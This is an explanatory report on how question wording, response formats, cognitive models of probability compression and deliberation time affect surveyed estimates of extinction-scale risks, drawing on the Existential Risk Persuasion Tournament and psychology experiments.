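# How deliberation time and question format affect estimates of extinction-scale risks

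## What a question about extinction risk asks of a person

In surveys of extinction risk, people estimate how likely humanity is to die out by some date, and from which cause: nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers call the process of obtaining these estimates elicitation, which includes the wording of the question, the answer scale and the procedure around both. Human extinction is an unprecedented catastrophe, so no one can calculate how often it has happened in the past.

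Many of the best-known estimates of extinction-scale risks come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 domain experts and superforecasters estimated these risks and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with top records in tournaments on questions that organisers can check within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election.

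Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist answered 3%, and the median superforecaster answered 0.38%. To answer such a question, a respondent has to decide what would count as the event and by when it must happen, form a belief about it, and turn that belief into a number. Respondents can disagree or make mistakes at each step.

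### Fixing the event and the date

The answer to a question about extinction risk depends partly on whether a few thousand survivors would count as extinction. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Several teams cited this threshold as a reason for low probabilities, arguing that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down isolated communities. A respondent who pictures the end of civilisation without considering survivors on remote islands is answering a different question.

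Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Institute, said in an interview that the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from people finding AI annoying to the death of everyone (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Forecasters got about three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant. Definitions also vary in the wider field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates and had to let "existential risk" cover extinction, civilisational collapse and major catastrophes associated with either.

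Forecasters in the XPT also estimated the chance of a milder event, the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. With AI as the cause, specialists put this at 12%, compared with 3% for extinction, and superforecasters put it at about 2%, compared with 0.38%. So a respondent who reads "extinction" loosely can give an answer four or five times higher without holding a different view about AI.

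Respondents also have to decide what "causes" means. If an AI system helps someone build a pathogen that kills everyone, one respondent will attribute the extinction to AI and another to a pandemic. The date in the question also matters more than it seems to. XPT superforecasters put AI-caused extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so their estimate for 2100 was 3,800 times their estimate for 2030.

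Estimating an extinction risk also requires an assumption about what people will do to reduce it. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", in which people keep working against a risk about as hard as they do now, and they suspect that this overstates the danger. Some survey respondents will assume the same, while others will factor in the laws and safeguards they expect. Unless the questionnaire addresses this, readers can't tell which assumption a respondent made.

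### Forming a belief without past cases

Probability is commonly understood in two ways. On the frequency view, it is how often something happens over many trials, such as the share of people killed by lightning. On the degree-of-belief view, it is how strongly a person expects something, given their reasons, and it should change with new evidence. The two can be the same number for lightning, but there are no repeated trials of extinction to count. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once".

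Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the risk of extinction has been low. Extinction leaves no observers, so anyone alive to check would find that humanity had survived, however high the risk had been.

XPT participants also estimated the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid strikes, for which there are data on past events. Experts and superforecasters gave virtually identical answers of around 0.004%. Karger took this to mean that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. The two groups differed widely on AI and nuclear war, for which there is much less historical data.

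When there is little historical data on an event, analysts often break it into a chain of steps and multiply the probabilities. Two published analyses did this for a pandemic starting from laboratory research that alters influenza viruses, multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that containment then fails. Although both used the same model, Beard and colleagues report that the two answers differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. If specialists with a formula and published research can disagree this much, it is understandable if members of the public struggle to write a number in a blank box.

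### Turning the belief into a number

Even a respondent who has a view probably holds it in words, which are hard to convert into a probability. Rodriguez remarked that "AI risk is high" could mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and, when pressed for a number, offered something like 15%. That is a paraphrase of one remark, and Khan may have meant exactly 15%, but most people who work on these risks would not call that figure optimistic.

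A respondent can express the same belief in four formats. A percentage is the probability times a hundred. In the 1-in-X format, X is one divided by the probability. Odds compare the chance that the event happens with the chance that it does not, p/(1−p), so a 1-in-20 chance means odds of 1 to 19. People often call the 1-in-X format "odds" too, which makes little difference for tiny probabilities because the two are nearly equal. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. This report uses base 10, so one unit is a factor of ten in the odds. Zero log-odds is an even chance.

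| Percentage | 1-in-X | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 0.00001% | 1 in 10 million | 1 to 9,999,999 | −7.00 |

In a world of eight billion people, the three rows correspond to 400 million, 8 million and 800 expected deaths, which is why ratios matter at the low end. Karger gives the example that 3% and 0.3% differ by less than three percentage points, but the expected damage is ten times higher at 3%, while 50% and 60% may lead to much the same decision. On a log-odds scale, the step from 0.3% to 3% is 1.01 units, and the step from 50% to 60% is only 0.18.

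Log-odds are also convenient because a piece of evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever the starting estimate. Evidence that is five times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not multiplies the odds by five, which adds 0.70 to the log-odds. Someone who started at 1 in 10 moves to about 36%, and someone who started at 1 in 10,000 moves to about 1 in 2,000. Both have treated the same evidence correctly, but their estimates are still far apart. Beard and colleagues argue that starting beliefs matter far more here than in ordinary science, where evidence keeps coming and eventually outweighs them.

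A slider that runs from 0 to 100 in whole numbers has no values between 0 and 1%. A respondent who believes the risk is 1 in 10 million must choose either 0, which means the event is impossible, or 1%, which is 100,000 times too high. Even with finer steps, a slider ten centimetres long would place 1% one millimetre from the left end, 0.1% a tenth of a millimetre from it, and 1 in 10 million about ten nanometres from it, a distance too small for any screen to show.

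On a ten-centimetre logarithmic line running from 1 in 10 million to certainty, each order of magnitude gets about 1.4 centimetres, so the region below 1% takes up 7.1 centimetres. At the other end, 40% and 60% are only 2.5 millimetres apart. A logarithmic line also has no place for zero, so the designer has to choose where it stops. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists among the field's basic problems that people cannot report fine distinctions between small probabilities if the response options leave no room for them.

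### Four things that go by the name of "more thinking"

An obvious response is to have respondents deliberate, or think for longer before answering, which could mean any of four different treatments. A survey can provide any one of them without the others.

Time alone means more seconds or minutes before the answer, with nothing else changed. A survey designer can impose it by locking the answer box for a while. Instructed reflection means telling the respondent how to use the time, such as by writing down why the first answer might be wrong or checking that the figure for 2050 is no higher than the one for 2100. New information means facts or arguments the respondent did not have before. Discussion means an exchange with other people, who may disagree.

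In practice, the effects of new information, extra time and discussion are hard to separate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed lower than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez moved to about 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. The lightning figure is the most likely reason for the change, but Rodriguez also had a little more time and someone to talk to, and this is only one exchange on a podcast. Karger thought that nobody knows whether long deliberation produces better answers to questions like this than a quick guess does.

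The XPT combined these influences on a larger scale. Participants first answered alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said, writing out their reasons at every stage. If an answer changed between the first stage and the last, the cause could be the passage of time, the writing, the facts, the arguments or, as Karger pointed out, news during those months. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they were. A later project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, focused more on discussion. It asked 22 people to work out together which events before 2030 would most change their minds about the probability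 of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which one camp put at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

### Why nobody can score the answer in time

The usual way to test whether a method of asking improves forecasts is to score the forecasts against what happened. In the version of the Brier rule that Karger and colleagues use, a forecast scores 2(1−f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

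Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be given a Brier score until 2100, decades after they are needed, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to calculate the score. If humanity survives, someone who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.005, someone who said 0.1% gets 0.000002, and someone who said 1 in 10 million gets practically zero. The lowest forecast gets the best score, even if the true risk was 5% and humanity was lucky.

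Luck would average out over many similar events, but the number of events needed grows quickly as the risk gets smaller. It takes about 300 independent chances without a disaster before a true rate of 1% starts to look implausible (0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05). For a rate of one in a million, it takes about three million chances.

One way around this is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what a group of other careful forecasters will say, and the organisers can check those predictions within days. Karger described a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. Those paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as those paid for matching the truth, and both did better than people with no incentive. The XPT used the method for its long-range questions, but Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams may only reflect shared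 misconceptions. Trusting whoever does best on near-term questions does not help either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the XPT questions that have already resolved was unrelated to views on long-run risk.

The remaining evidence is borrowed from cases with known answers. In lottery experiments the researcher sets the probability, so the true figure is exact, but respondents are usually told it and have no belief to form. Known hazards, such as lightning or bee stings, do require an estimate, which can be checked against death statistics. They are not novel, though, because a base rate exists even if the respondent has never seen it. Karger suggests working outward from these hazards, for example by asking how likely a random person is to be killed by lightning fifty years from now, when technology may have changed the rate.

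Short-range forecasts are the most similar to estimates of extinction risk, since each is about a particular event that has not happened yet. The largest body of these forecasts includes the four geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* lists their questions as ranging from pandemics to changes of leadership. But most of what forecasting research has established, Karger said, concerns questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and almost nobody puts the probability of extinction in that range.

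Anyone drafting a questionnaire has to rely on this borrowed evidence to decide how much time to give people and how to ask the question. Both choices matter, given that members of the public who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 2% put it at 1 in 30 million when the Institute asked differently.

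## Why estimates of very small probabilities are pulled upward

The probabilities people state are usually too high for rare events and tend to be too low for common ones. They therefore cover a narrower range than the true probabilities, and often a narrower range than people's own beliefs. This narrowing is called scale compression.

Anyone designing a survey about extinction needs to know why respondents overestimate very small probabilities. More time to answer might lower their estimates if they overshoot because they stop thinking too soon, but it may change nothing if the cause is unreliable memory or the way they turn a belief into a number. Psychologists have models of each explanation, but have tested them mainly on questions about the weather.

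### What people believe about causes of death

The most famous evidence comes from known hazards. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. For scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Judged, given the motor accident figure | Judged, given the electrocution figure |
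|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Participants estimated that smallpox killed 88 or 37 people a year, depending on the group, although nobody in the United States had died of it since 1949. Actual annual deaths from the other causes range from 1 to about 1.7 million, more than six orders of magnitude, while the estimates span between three and four. The group that had seen the larger reference figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand.

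In another experiment, 111 students compared causes of death in pairs and judged how many times more likely one was than the other. On the line Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted, a true ratio of 100,000 to 1 corresponded to a judged ratio of about 100 to 1. There was no such compression when the task used English words instead (how much more common is "the" than "cork"?). So participants could judge large ratios when they knew the material well, and the compression has something to do with how little people know about causes of death.

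In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser repeated in Germany an earlier study of how people estimate the frequency of hazards, and argued that much of the apparent overestimation of rare hazards comes from random error. When two sets of numbers are imperfectly correlated, the items at the extreme of one set are on average less extreme in the other. If a researcher sorts hazards by their true frequency, the rarest ones will therefore seem overestimated. When Hertwig and colleagues sorted the same data by people's estimates, the result reversed, and the hazards people judged rare were more common than they thought. The curves from the two ways of sorting were not the mirror images that random error alone would produce, so it may not be the full explanation.

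The finding that people overstate truly rare hazards doesn't justify lowering every low estimate in an extinction survey, because readers see only the estimates, not the true risks. Some of the lowest estimates will be low because respondents underestimated the risk.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, used data from the United States, Germany and Switzerland to test the popular explanation that people overestimate dramatic deaths because newspapers are full of them. Newspapers and other media overrepresented dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates were reliably tilted towards those causes only in the original American data. People seemed to draw on deaths among their family and acquaintances. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that films about killer robots inflate estimates of AI risk. However, respondents can't draw on deaths among people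 they know when they estimate the risk of human extinction, so they may have little except films to go on.

### Three models of compression

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine someone who estimates a probability by counting. The person goes through *m* remembered episodes, checks whether the event happened in each, and divides the count by *m*. Each check has a small probability *d* of going wrong, in either direction. If the event really occurs in a share *p* of the episodes, the average estimate is

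(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

If a person remembers 10,000 days, one of which contains the event, and has a 1% chance of misreading each day, they will almost certainly read the one real instance correctly but also misread about 100 of the other 9,999 days as instances. They will count about 101 instances and estimate the probability as 1.01% instead of 0.01%. The errors don't cancel out because a rare event has far more non-instances than instances to misread. They do cancel when the true probability is 50%, and above 50% the estimate is too low.

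The average estimate can't fall below *d*, however rare the event. If a survey asks respondents to estimate the risk of extinction from *n* separate causes and then the total risk, the estimates for the causes will add up to more than the total by (*n* − 1)*d* on average. With *d* = 1%, a person whose memories imply a total risk of 0.1% would put the total at 1.1%, and their estimates for five separate causes would sum to 5.1%. Asking for the chance that humanity survives doesn't remove the bias, because the average answer is too low by exactly as much as the average estimate of extinction is too high.

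Costello and Watts argue that such errors are noise. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). People's estimates of all four quantities are biased, but if each contains the same amount of noise, the biases cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. In two experiments the average difference was very close to zero, as expected if the errors are noise. If people used unrelated rules of thumb for each question, there would be no reason for the biases to cancel.

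Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, keep the counting but replace the misreading with caution. Their person calls up *N* instances, either remembered or imagined, and counts those in which the event happens. A small sample is a poor guide. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it would be foolish to conclude that they will always hit it. So the person behaves as if they had seen β extra successes and β extra failures, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. The average estimate is then

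(*Np* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

Here *p* is the probability implied by the person's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. The number β measures how cautious the person is. Setting it to 1 means treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand.

Suppose that a respondent's beliefs imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, and that β is 1. With 10 mental samples, the average estimate is (0.001 + 1)/12, or about 8%. With 100 samples it is 1.01/102, or about 1%, and with 1,000 it is 1.1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The table compares these estimates with those of someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10 million, and with the noise model when *d* is fixed at 1%.

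| Instances considered | Sampler, belief of 1 in 10,000 | Sampler, belief of 1 in 10 million | Noise model, belief of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 1.01% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 1.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Two people whose beliefs differ by a factor of 1,000 give practically the same answer until they have drawn thousands of samples. With 10 samples, 99.9% of those who believe the chance is 1 in 10,000 would find no instance of the catastrophe, and each would answer exactly 1/12. Their answers depend on how many samples they drew and how cautious they are, and give almost no information about the catastrophe. A smaller β lowers the answers without changing the pattern. Zhu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.27 from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance". With that value, the first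 three estimates in the table would be about 2.6%, 0.28% and 0.04%.

The third model works on log-odds. Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney, in *Ubiquitous Log Odds* (2012), fitted one equation to data from tasks as different as judging how often letters occur in English and choosing between lotteries:

log-odds of the estimate = γ × (log-odds of *p*) + (1 − γ) × (log-odds of *p*₀)

The fixed point *p*₀ is the probability that people report without distortion, and γ is the fraction of a belief's distance from *p*₀, measured in log-odds, that remains in the reported estimate. If *p*₀ is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so the reported log-odds are γ times the log-odds of the belief. With γ = 0.6, a belief of 1 in 10,000 has base-10 log-odds of about −4, which shrink to −2.4, an estimate of 0.4%. A belief of 1 in 10 million shrinks from −7 to −4.2, an estimate of about 1 in 16,000.

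This model has no floor, so respondents with very different beliefs still give different answers, though the answers are closer together than the beliefs. In principle, an analyst who knew γ and *p*₀ could recover the beliefs from the answers, which is impossible under the other two models because answers about very rare events converge on the same value. But Zhang and Maloney found that γ and *p*₀ vary with the task, and nobody can measure them for extinction.

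The data on causes of death don't show which shape is right. The curve that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted to the motor accident group is nearly flat at the bottom. As actual deaths rise from 1 to 10, the judged figure grows by only a quarter, while from 100,000 to a million it grows sixfold. The curve seems to have a floor at about 190 deaths in a population of 205 million, or roughly 1 in a million. To get that low with β = 1, the sampler would need a million samples per question. The respondents must have used something besides counting, and an obvious candidate is the reference figure they had just read.

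### Whether thinking longer would help

If people draw more samples when they think for longer, the sampler implies that the overestimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Under the noise model, more thinking reduces the scatter of estimates but doesn't change their average. Costello and Watts give the variance of an estimate as *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*, so with *d* = 1%, estimates typically vary by about one percentage point either way for a person who checks 100 memories, and by about a tenth of a point for a person who checks 10,000. Both people's estimates are centered on the same wrong value of 1.01%. A group that deliberated for longer would agree more closely but be no more accurate on average, and a survey designer could easily mistake the closer agreement for progress.

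Researchers can't tell which model is correct from average answers to simple questions. Zhu and colleagues show that the two formulas become identical when *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). With β = 1, for example, a misreading rate of 1% gives the same averages as a cautious person with 98 samples. To tell the models apart, researchers have to look at other kinds of question, the spread of answers, or the effect of giving people more time.

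Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students to type whole-number percentages for the chance of one event given another, such as the chance that a random day in England is frosty if it is icy. In the noise model, a person answers by dividing one noisy count by another, so certain combinations of answers should average exactly zero. In the sampler, those combinations should not average zero if the two events are closely linked. Seven of eight combinations differed from zero, and the sampler described 40 of the 59 participants best. In a second experiment, it did best for 52 of 84 students.

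The spread of individual answers gave more mixed evidence. The sampler fitted better than the noise model if the researchers assumed that people draw at most 17 samples. When they allowed larger samples, neither model fitted better in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted better in the second. Zhu and colleagues also concede that a noise model that treated conditional questions differently would match their averages. Participants judged ordinary weather on a scale with no values between 0 and 1%, so applying either formula to a probability of 1 in 10,000 is an extrapolation.

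None of this involved giving people more time, so the claim that people take more samples when they have longer needs separate evidence. Some comes from research on perception. In *On the role of time in perceptual decision making* (2015), Lengyel, Popović and colleagues showed five people a few short lines for between 50 and 600 milliseconds and had them reproduce the angle of one line, drawing a longer stroke when they were less sure. Their errors stopped shrinking after about 133 milliseconds, but the match between error and reported uncertainty kept improving until about 400. That should happen if people keep sampling from a mental picture that is already complete. If they were still taking in information from the screen, the match should have stayed level or declined. This is good evidence, but it covers only about half a second of looking at lines.

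Response times could show whether the same thing happens in judgment. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the sampling idea so that one process generates both the answer and the time it takes. The model is meant to reproduce broad patterns across many tasks, and the paper doesn't estimate how many samples people draw in a minute of thought. Observed response times can also mislead. In the experiment with the lines, slower answers were less accurate, presumably because people took longer over the harder trials. The same problem arises if slow respondents to a survey give higher extinction estimates, and only randomly assigning people different amounts of time avoids it. Experiments on lotteries under time pressure do assign the time at random, and *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) cites a finding that haste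 makes choices more erratic, which is compatible with both models.

Evidence on effort is mixed. In simple choice tasks, people pick the better option more consistently when the rewards are larger. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people draw more samples when the stakes are higher. But when Hertwig and colleagues paid participants for accurate estimates of known hazards, accuracy did not improve. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about the likely sources of their errors, such as uneven newspaper coverage and vivid memories, but participants still could not correct their errors.

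Even if the sampler model is right, people would need very many samples to estimate tiny probabilities accurately. At an invented rate of one independent sample per second, 1,000 samples would take 17 minutes, and a belief of 1 in 10,000 would still be overstated elevenfold. Reducing the estimate to twice the right value would take nearly three hours. The members of the public who put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 1 in 30 million would have needed almost a year of sampling at this rate, so they evidently reached that figure some other way. Changing the question can move answers much further than a plausible amount of extra sampling.

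### Uncertainty about the answer and "fifty-fifty"

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied compression by asking people how sure they were of their own answers. They call the doubt people report *cognitive uncertainty*, which is also the title of their 2023 paper. In lottery choices, belief-updating exercises and forecasts of economic variables, people who were less sure responded less to the actual probabilities, and their answers lay closer to the middle. The same thing happened when the experimenters made a problem more complicated. This fits the sampler well, since a person with few samples has good reason to be unsure and to rely on the extra β, but it would also fit a person who doesn't know how to turn a feeling into a number.

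For extinction questions, the finding suggests that a high average estimate can come from confusion as well as worry. Respondents who find the question baffling will give answers nearer the middle of the scale, which is far too high for a risk of 1 in 10,000. This is a conjecture based on lotteries and economic forecasts, but a survey designer can easily check it by asking respondents how sure they are of their estimates.

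Zhu and Griffiths (2024), who tested language models against the same formulas in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, consider the extreme case in which a person draws no samples. The formula then reduces to β/(2β), so the estimate is 50% whatever the event.

Respondents who answer 50% may not mean it as a probability. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often use the number for the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean that they have no idea. A few such answers can greatly raise the mean. If 95% of respondents say 1 in 10,000 and 5% say 50% because they don't know, the mean is 2.5%, about 250 times what nearly everyone said. Careless answers on a bounded scale have a similar effect, but someone who writes 50 to mean "don't know" is answering honestly on a questionnaire that offers no other way to say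 so.

### When people underestimate rare events

Besides compression, the way people learn about a rare event affects how they respond to it. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which some students read descriptions of lotteries and others learned about the same lotteries by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes. When the choice was between a 10% chance of 32 points and a certain 3 points, 48% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who learned from experience. People who learn from experience tend to act as though rare events were rarer than they are, and researchers call the difference between the two groups the description–experience gap.

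Small samples explain much of it. A person who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32 points, and may reasonably conclude that they rarely or never come up. The experiment measured choices, so it doesn't show directly what probabilities the students would have stated, but the same logic applies. If 1,000 people each recall 100 independent instances of an event with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and report the raw frequency, about 990 of them will say zero and 10 will say 1%. The average is right even though almost everyone has underestimated the rate.

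A shortage of samples can push an estimate up or down, depending on what people do when they find no instances of an event. They will say zero if they report the frequency they found, but overshoot if they allow for what a small sample might have missed, as in the sampler model. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who has lost the lottery every week for years doesn't conclude that winning is impossible, so people must make some allowance of this kind, at least when they know how the event could happen.

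No one has ever observed a human extinction. One respondent will take this as strong evidence and answer 0%, another will allow for what has not happened yet and answer 1%, and a third will answer 50% because they have no idea. All three may have drawn on the same evidence, so answers to an extinction question can cluster at 0% and 50%, and these clusters are a poor measure of how beliefs differ.

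### Counting instances of something that has never happened

Respondents have no memories of human extinction to draw on, so they have to use their imagination, and Zhu and colleagues allow for this. A respondent could imagine several ways the century might unfold and count those in which nobody is left at the end.

Counting imagined outcomes reveals only what the respondent already assumes. Someone throwing balls at a coconut has a decent sense of how balls fly, so the imagined throws resemble real ones. Nobody has a comparable sense of how an advanced AI system would behave or how governments would respond. With unlimited time, the respondent's estimate approaches the probability implied by their picture of the world. If that probability is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the estimate will be too. More time won't correct the picture without new information.

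Imagined scenarios are also far from independent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, compare thinking to a search among patches, as when people asked to name animals list several pets, then several African animals. A simple search that moves in small steps will probably never cross a wide stretch of unlikely possibilities to reach another patch. A respondent who begins with a film about a robot uprising may spend ten minutes on variations of it, producing only two or three independent samples, and never consider a future in which AI progress stalls, or one in which extinction happens slowly and by accident.

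The wording of a question affects where people start their mental search for instances. People give a different probability for "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" than for "a lawyer", although the two mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain that typical examples make instances easier to find and so raise the estimate, while obscure examples make the search less productive and lower it. If that applies to imagined catastrophes, an introduction that lists easily pictured routes to extinction would raise the answers and one that lists far-fetched routes would lower them, even though neither gives any evidence of how likely extinction is.

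Respondents can also count instances of something related, but they have to decide what counts as related. Someone who thinks of 100 major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, and applies the sampler's formula with β = 1 gets 1/102, or about 1% for the next invention. Someone who counts 300,000 years of human existence without an extinction gets about 1 in 300,000 per year, or roughly 0.02% by 2100. Both counted correctly and found zero extinctions, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

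## Deciding how many seconds or minutes to allow

A survey designer who suspects that respondents answer too quickly can lock the answer box for 20 seconds, or for two minutes. Nobody knows how this affects estimates of extinction risk, because no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different amounts of time for a question about extinction or any other unprecedented catastrophe. Karger said in a 2024 interview by Rodriguez and Harris that researchers can't say whether quick guesses are worse, and that still seems to be true.

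The experiments that vary deliberation time use other tasks, mostly choices between gambles with stated odds. A few ask participants to rate familiar hazards or answer general-knowledge questions, which is closer to answering a survey question but still very different from estimating the risk of extinction.

### Ways to vary the time

A deadline makes people answer within, say, seven seconds, while a forced delay stops them from answering until some time has passed. If a computer randomly assigns people to a deadline or a delay, any systematic difference between the two groups' answers is an effect of the procedure. Either the deadline or the delay could have caused the difference, and finding out which requires a third group with neither. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, note that many studies leave this group out.

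Another method is to ask for a fast answer and then let the same person reconsider. This shows how much each person's estimate changes, which a comparison of separate groups can't show. But by the second answer the person has read the question twice and committed to a number, so a change may have nothing to do with the extra time. The experimenter therefore also needs a comparison group of people who answer only once and without hurry.

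The simplest method is to let respondents take as long as they like and record their times. It is also the least informative, because people spend longer on questions they find hard. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) randomly varied how much it cost participants to take their time when choosing between gambles. The extra time that resulted from this variation led to fewer errors, even though slower choices were less often correct overall. In a survey, the slow respondents will also include slow readers and people who took a break.

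### Hurried choices between gambles

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiments on time pressure and risk. About 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria chose between a sure sum and a coin flip, such as €4 for certain or an even chance of €10. They made similar choices about losses. Some had to decide within seven seconds. Others had to wait before answering, seven seconds in Sweden and the United States and 20 seconds in Austria. The last of the four experiments added a group with no time limit.

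| Share of choices for the gamble | Deadline | Forced delay | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, all four experiments | 60.8% | 67.3% | – |
| Losses, all four experiments | 53.3% | 45.6% | – |
| Gains, last experiment | 59.5% | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| Losses, last experiment | 45.3% | 39.5% | 45.4% |

Overall, hurried people gambled less when they could win money and more when they could lose it. In the last experiment, however, hurried people treated losses just as people with no time limit did, and only the group forced to wait behaved differently. Without the group that had no limit, Kirchler and colleagues might have attributed the delay's effect to the deadline. The results for gains in that experiment are harder to interpret because the hurried and delayed groups both gambled less than the group with no limit.

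Haste also made people less consistent. Depending on the experiment, 17% to 29% of hurried participants contradicted themselves, for example by turning down a sure €4 for the gamble but accepting a sure €3, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait. Random clicking pulls any choice between two options towards an even split, so it can look like a change in attitude to risk. Random clicking can't be the whole explanation here, because hurried Americans gambled on losses 63% of the time and those who waited did so 54% of the time, so haste moved choices away from an even split.

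The attitudes to risk in these experiments have little bearing on an extinction survey, since participants knew that every gamble had a 50% chance. The extra inconsistency matters more, because careless answers inflate the mean. If a deadline caused 8% of respondents to answer at random between 0 and 100%, instead of 2%, the mean estimate of a tiny risk would rise by about three percentage points, while the median would hardly change. For comparison, the median AI specialist's estimate in the XPT was about 3%.

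In one task, participants compared probabilities by picking one of two bowls of jellybeans to draw from. The larger bowl held more winning beans, but they made up a smaller share of its total. Among hurried participants, 34% chose the larger bowl, compared with 28% of those with no time limit and 18% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. So a short wait helped some people attend to the share of winning beans instead of their number. A respondent who makes the same mistake with a 1-in-X answer could be wrong by orders of magnitude, although nobody in the experiment had to produce a number.

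Other experiments contradict Kirchler and colleagues on attitudes to risk. *Tempus fugit* compared a four-second deadline with no limit, instead of with a delay, and found that time pressure made no difference to choices about gains and made people more cautious about losses. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (2015), 40 people chose between options with stated chances of 10% to 90%. Under high time pressure they took the risky option in 40% of choices about gains, compared with 34% under low pressure, but that difference could easily be chance. For losses the figures were 32% and 38%. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the details of the task, so a designer can't assume that haste makes people more or less worried.

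### Whether haste blurs small probabilities

A more relevant question is whether hurried people distinguish less sharply between probabilities. In *Decision making under time pressure, modeled in a prospect theory framework*, Young, Goodie and colleagues (2012) asked people to price bets with and without time pressure. A price gives more information than a yes-or-no choice because it shows how much more a person values a bet when the chance of winning goes up. The researchers used the prices to estimate how people weighted probabilities.

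The estimates separate discriminability, which is how strongly a person's valuation responds to changes in probability, from attractiveness, which is how appealing the person finds risky bets in general. Discriminability plays much the same role as γ in the log-odds model of compression. For bets with only gains, time pressure made the bets more attractive but had no significant effect on discriminability. For bets with losses, it reduced discriminability.

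Extinction is a loss, so the second result is the worrying one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that haste lowers γ from 0.6 to 0.5 and the fixed point is 50%. A person who believes that the risk is 1 in 10,000 would then state 1% instead of 0.4%. But Young and colleagues told people the odds and asked what a bet was worth, which is a different task from putting a number on a belief. Estimates of distortion also depend on the model. *Risk and Reward Preferences under Time Pressure* describes an experiment with limits of one, three and five seconds. The apparent distortion of probabilities changed with the time allowed, but a model based on the average, spread and skew of the payoffs fitted the choices better than one with distorted probabilities.

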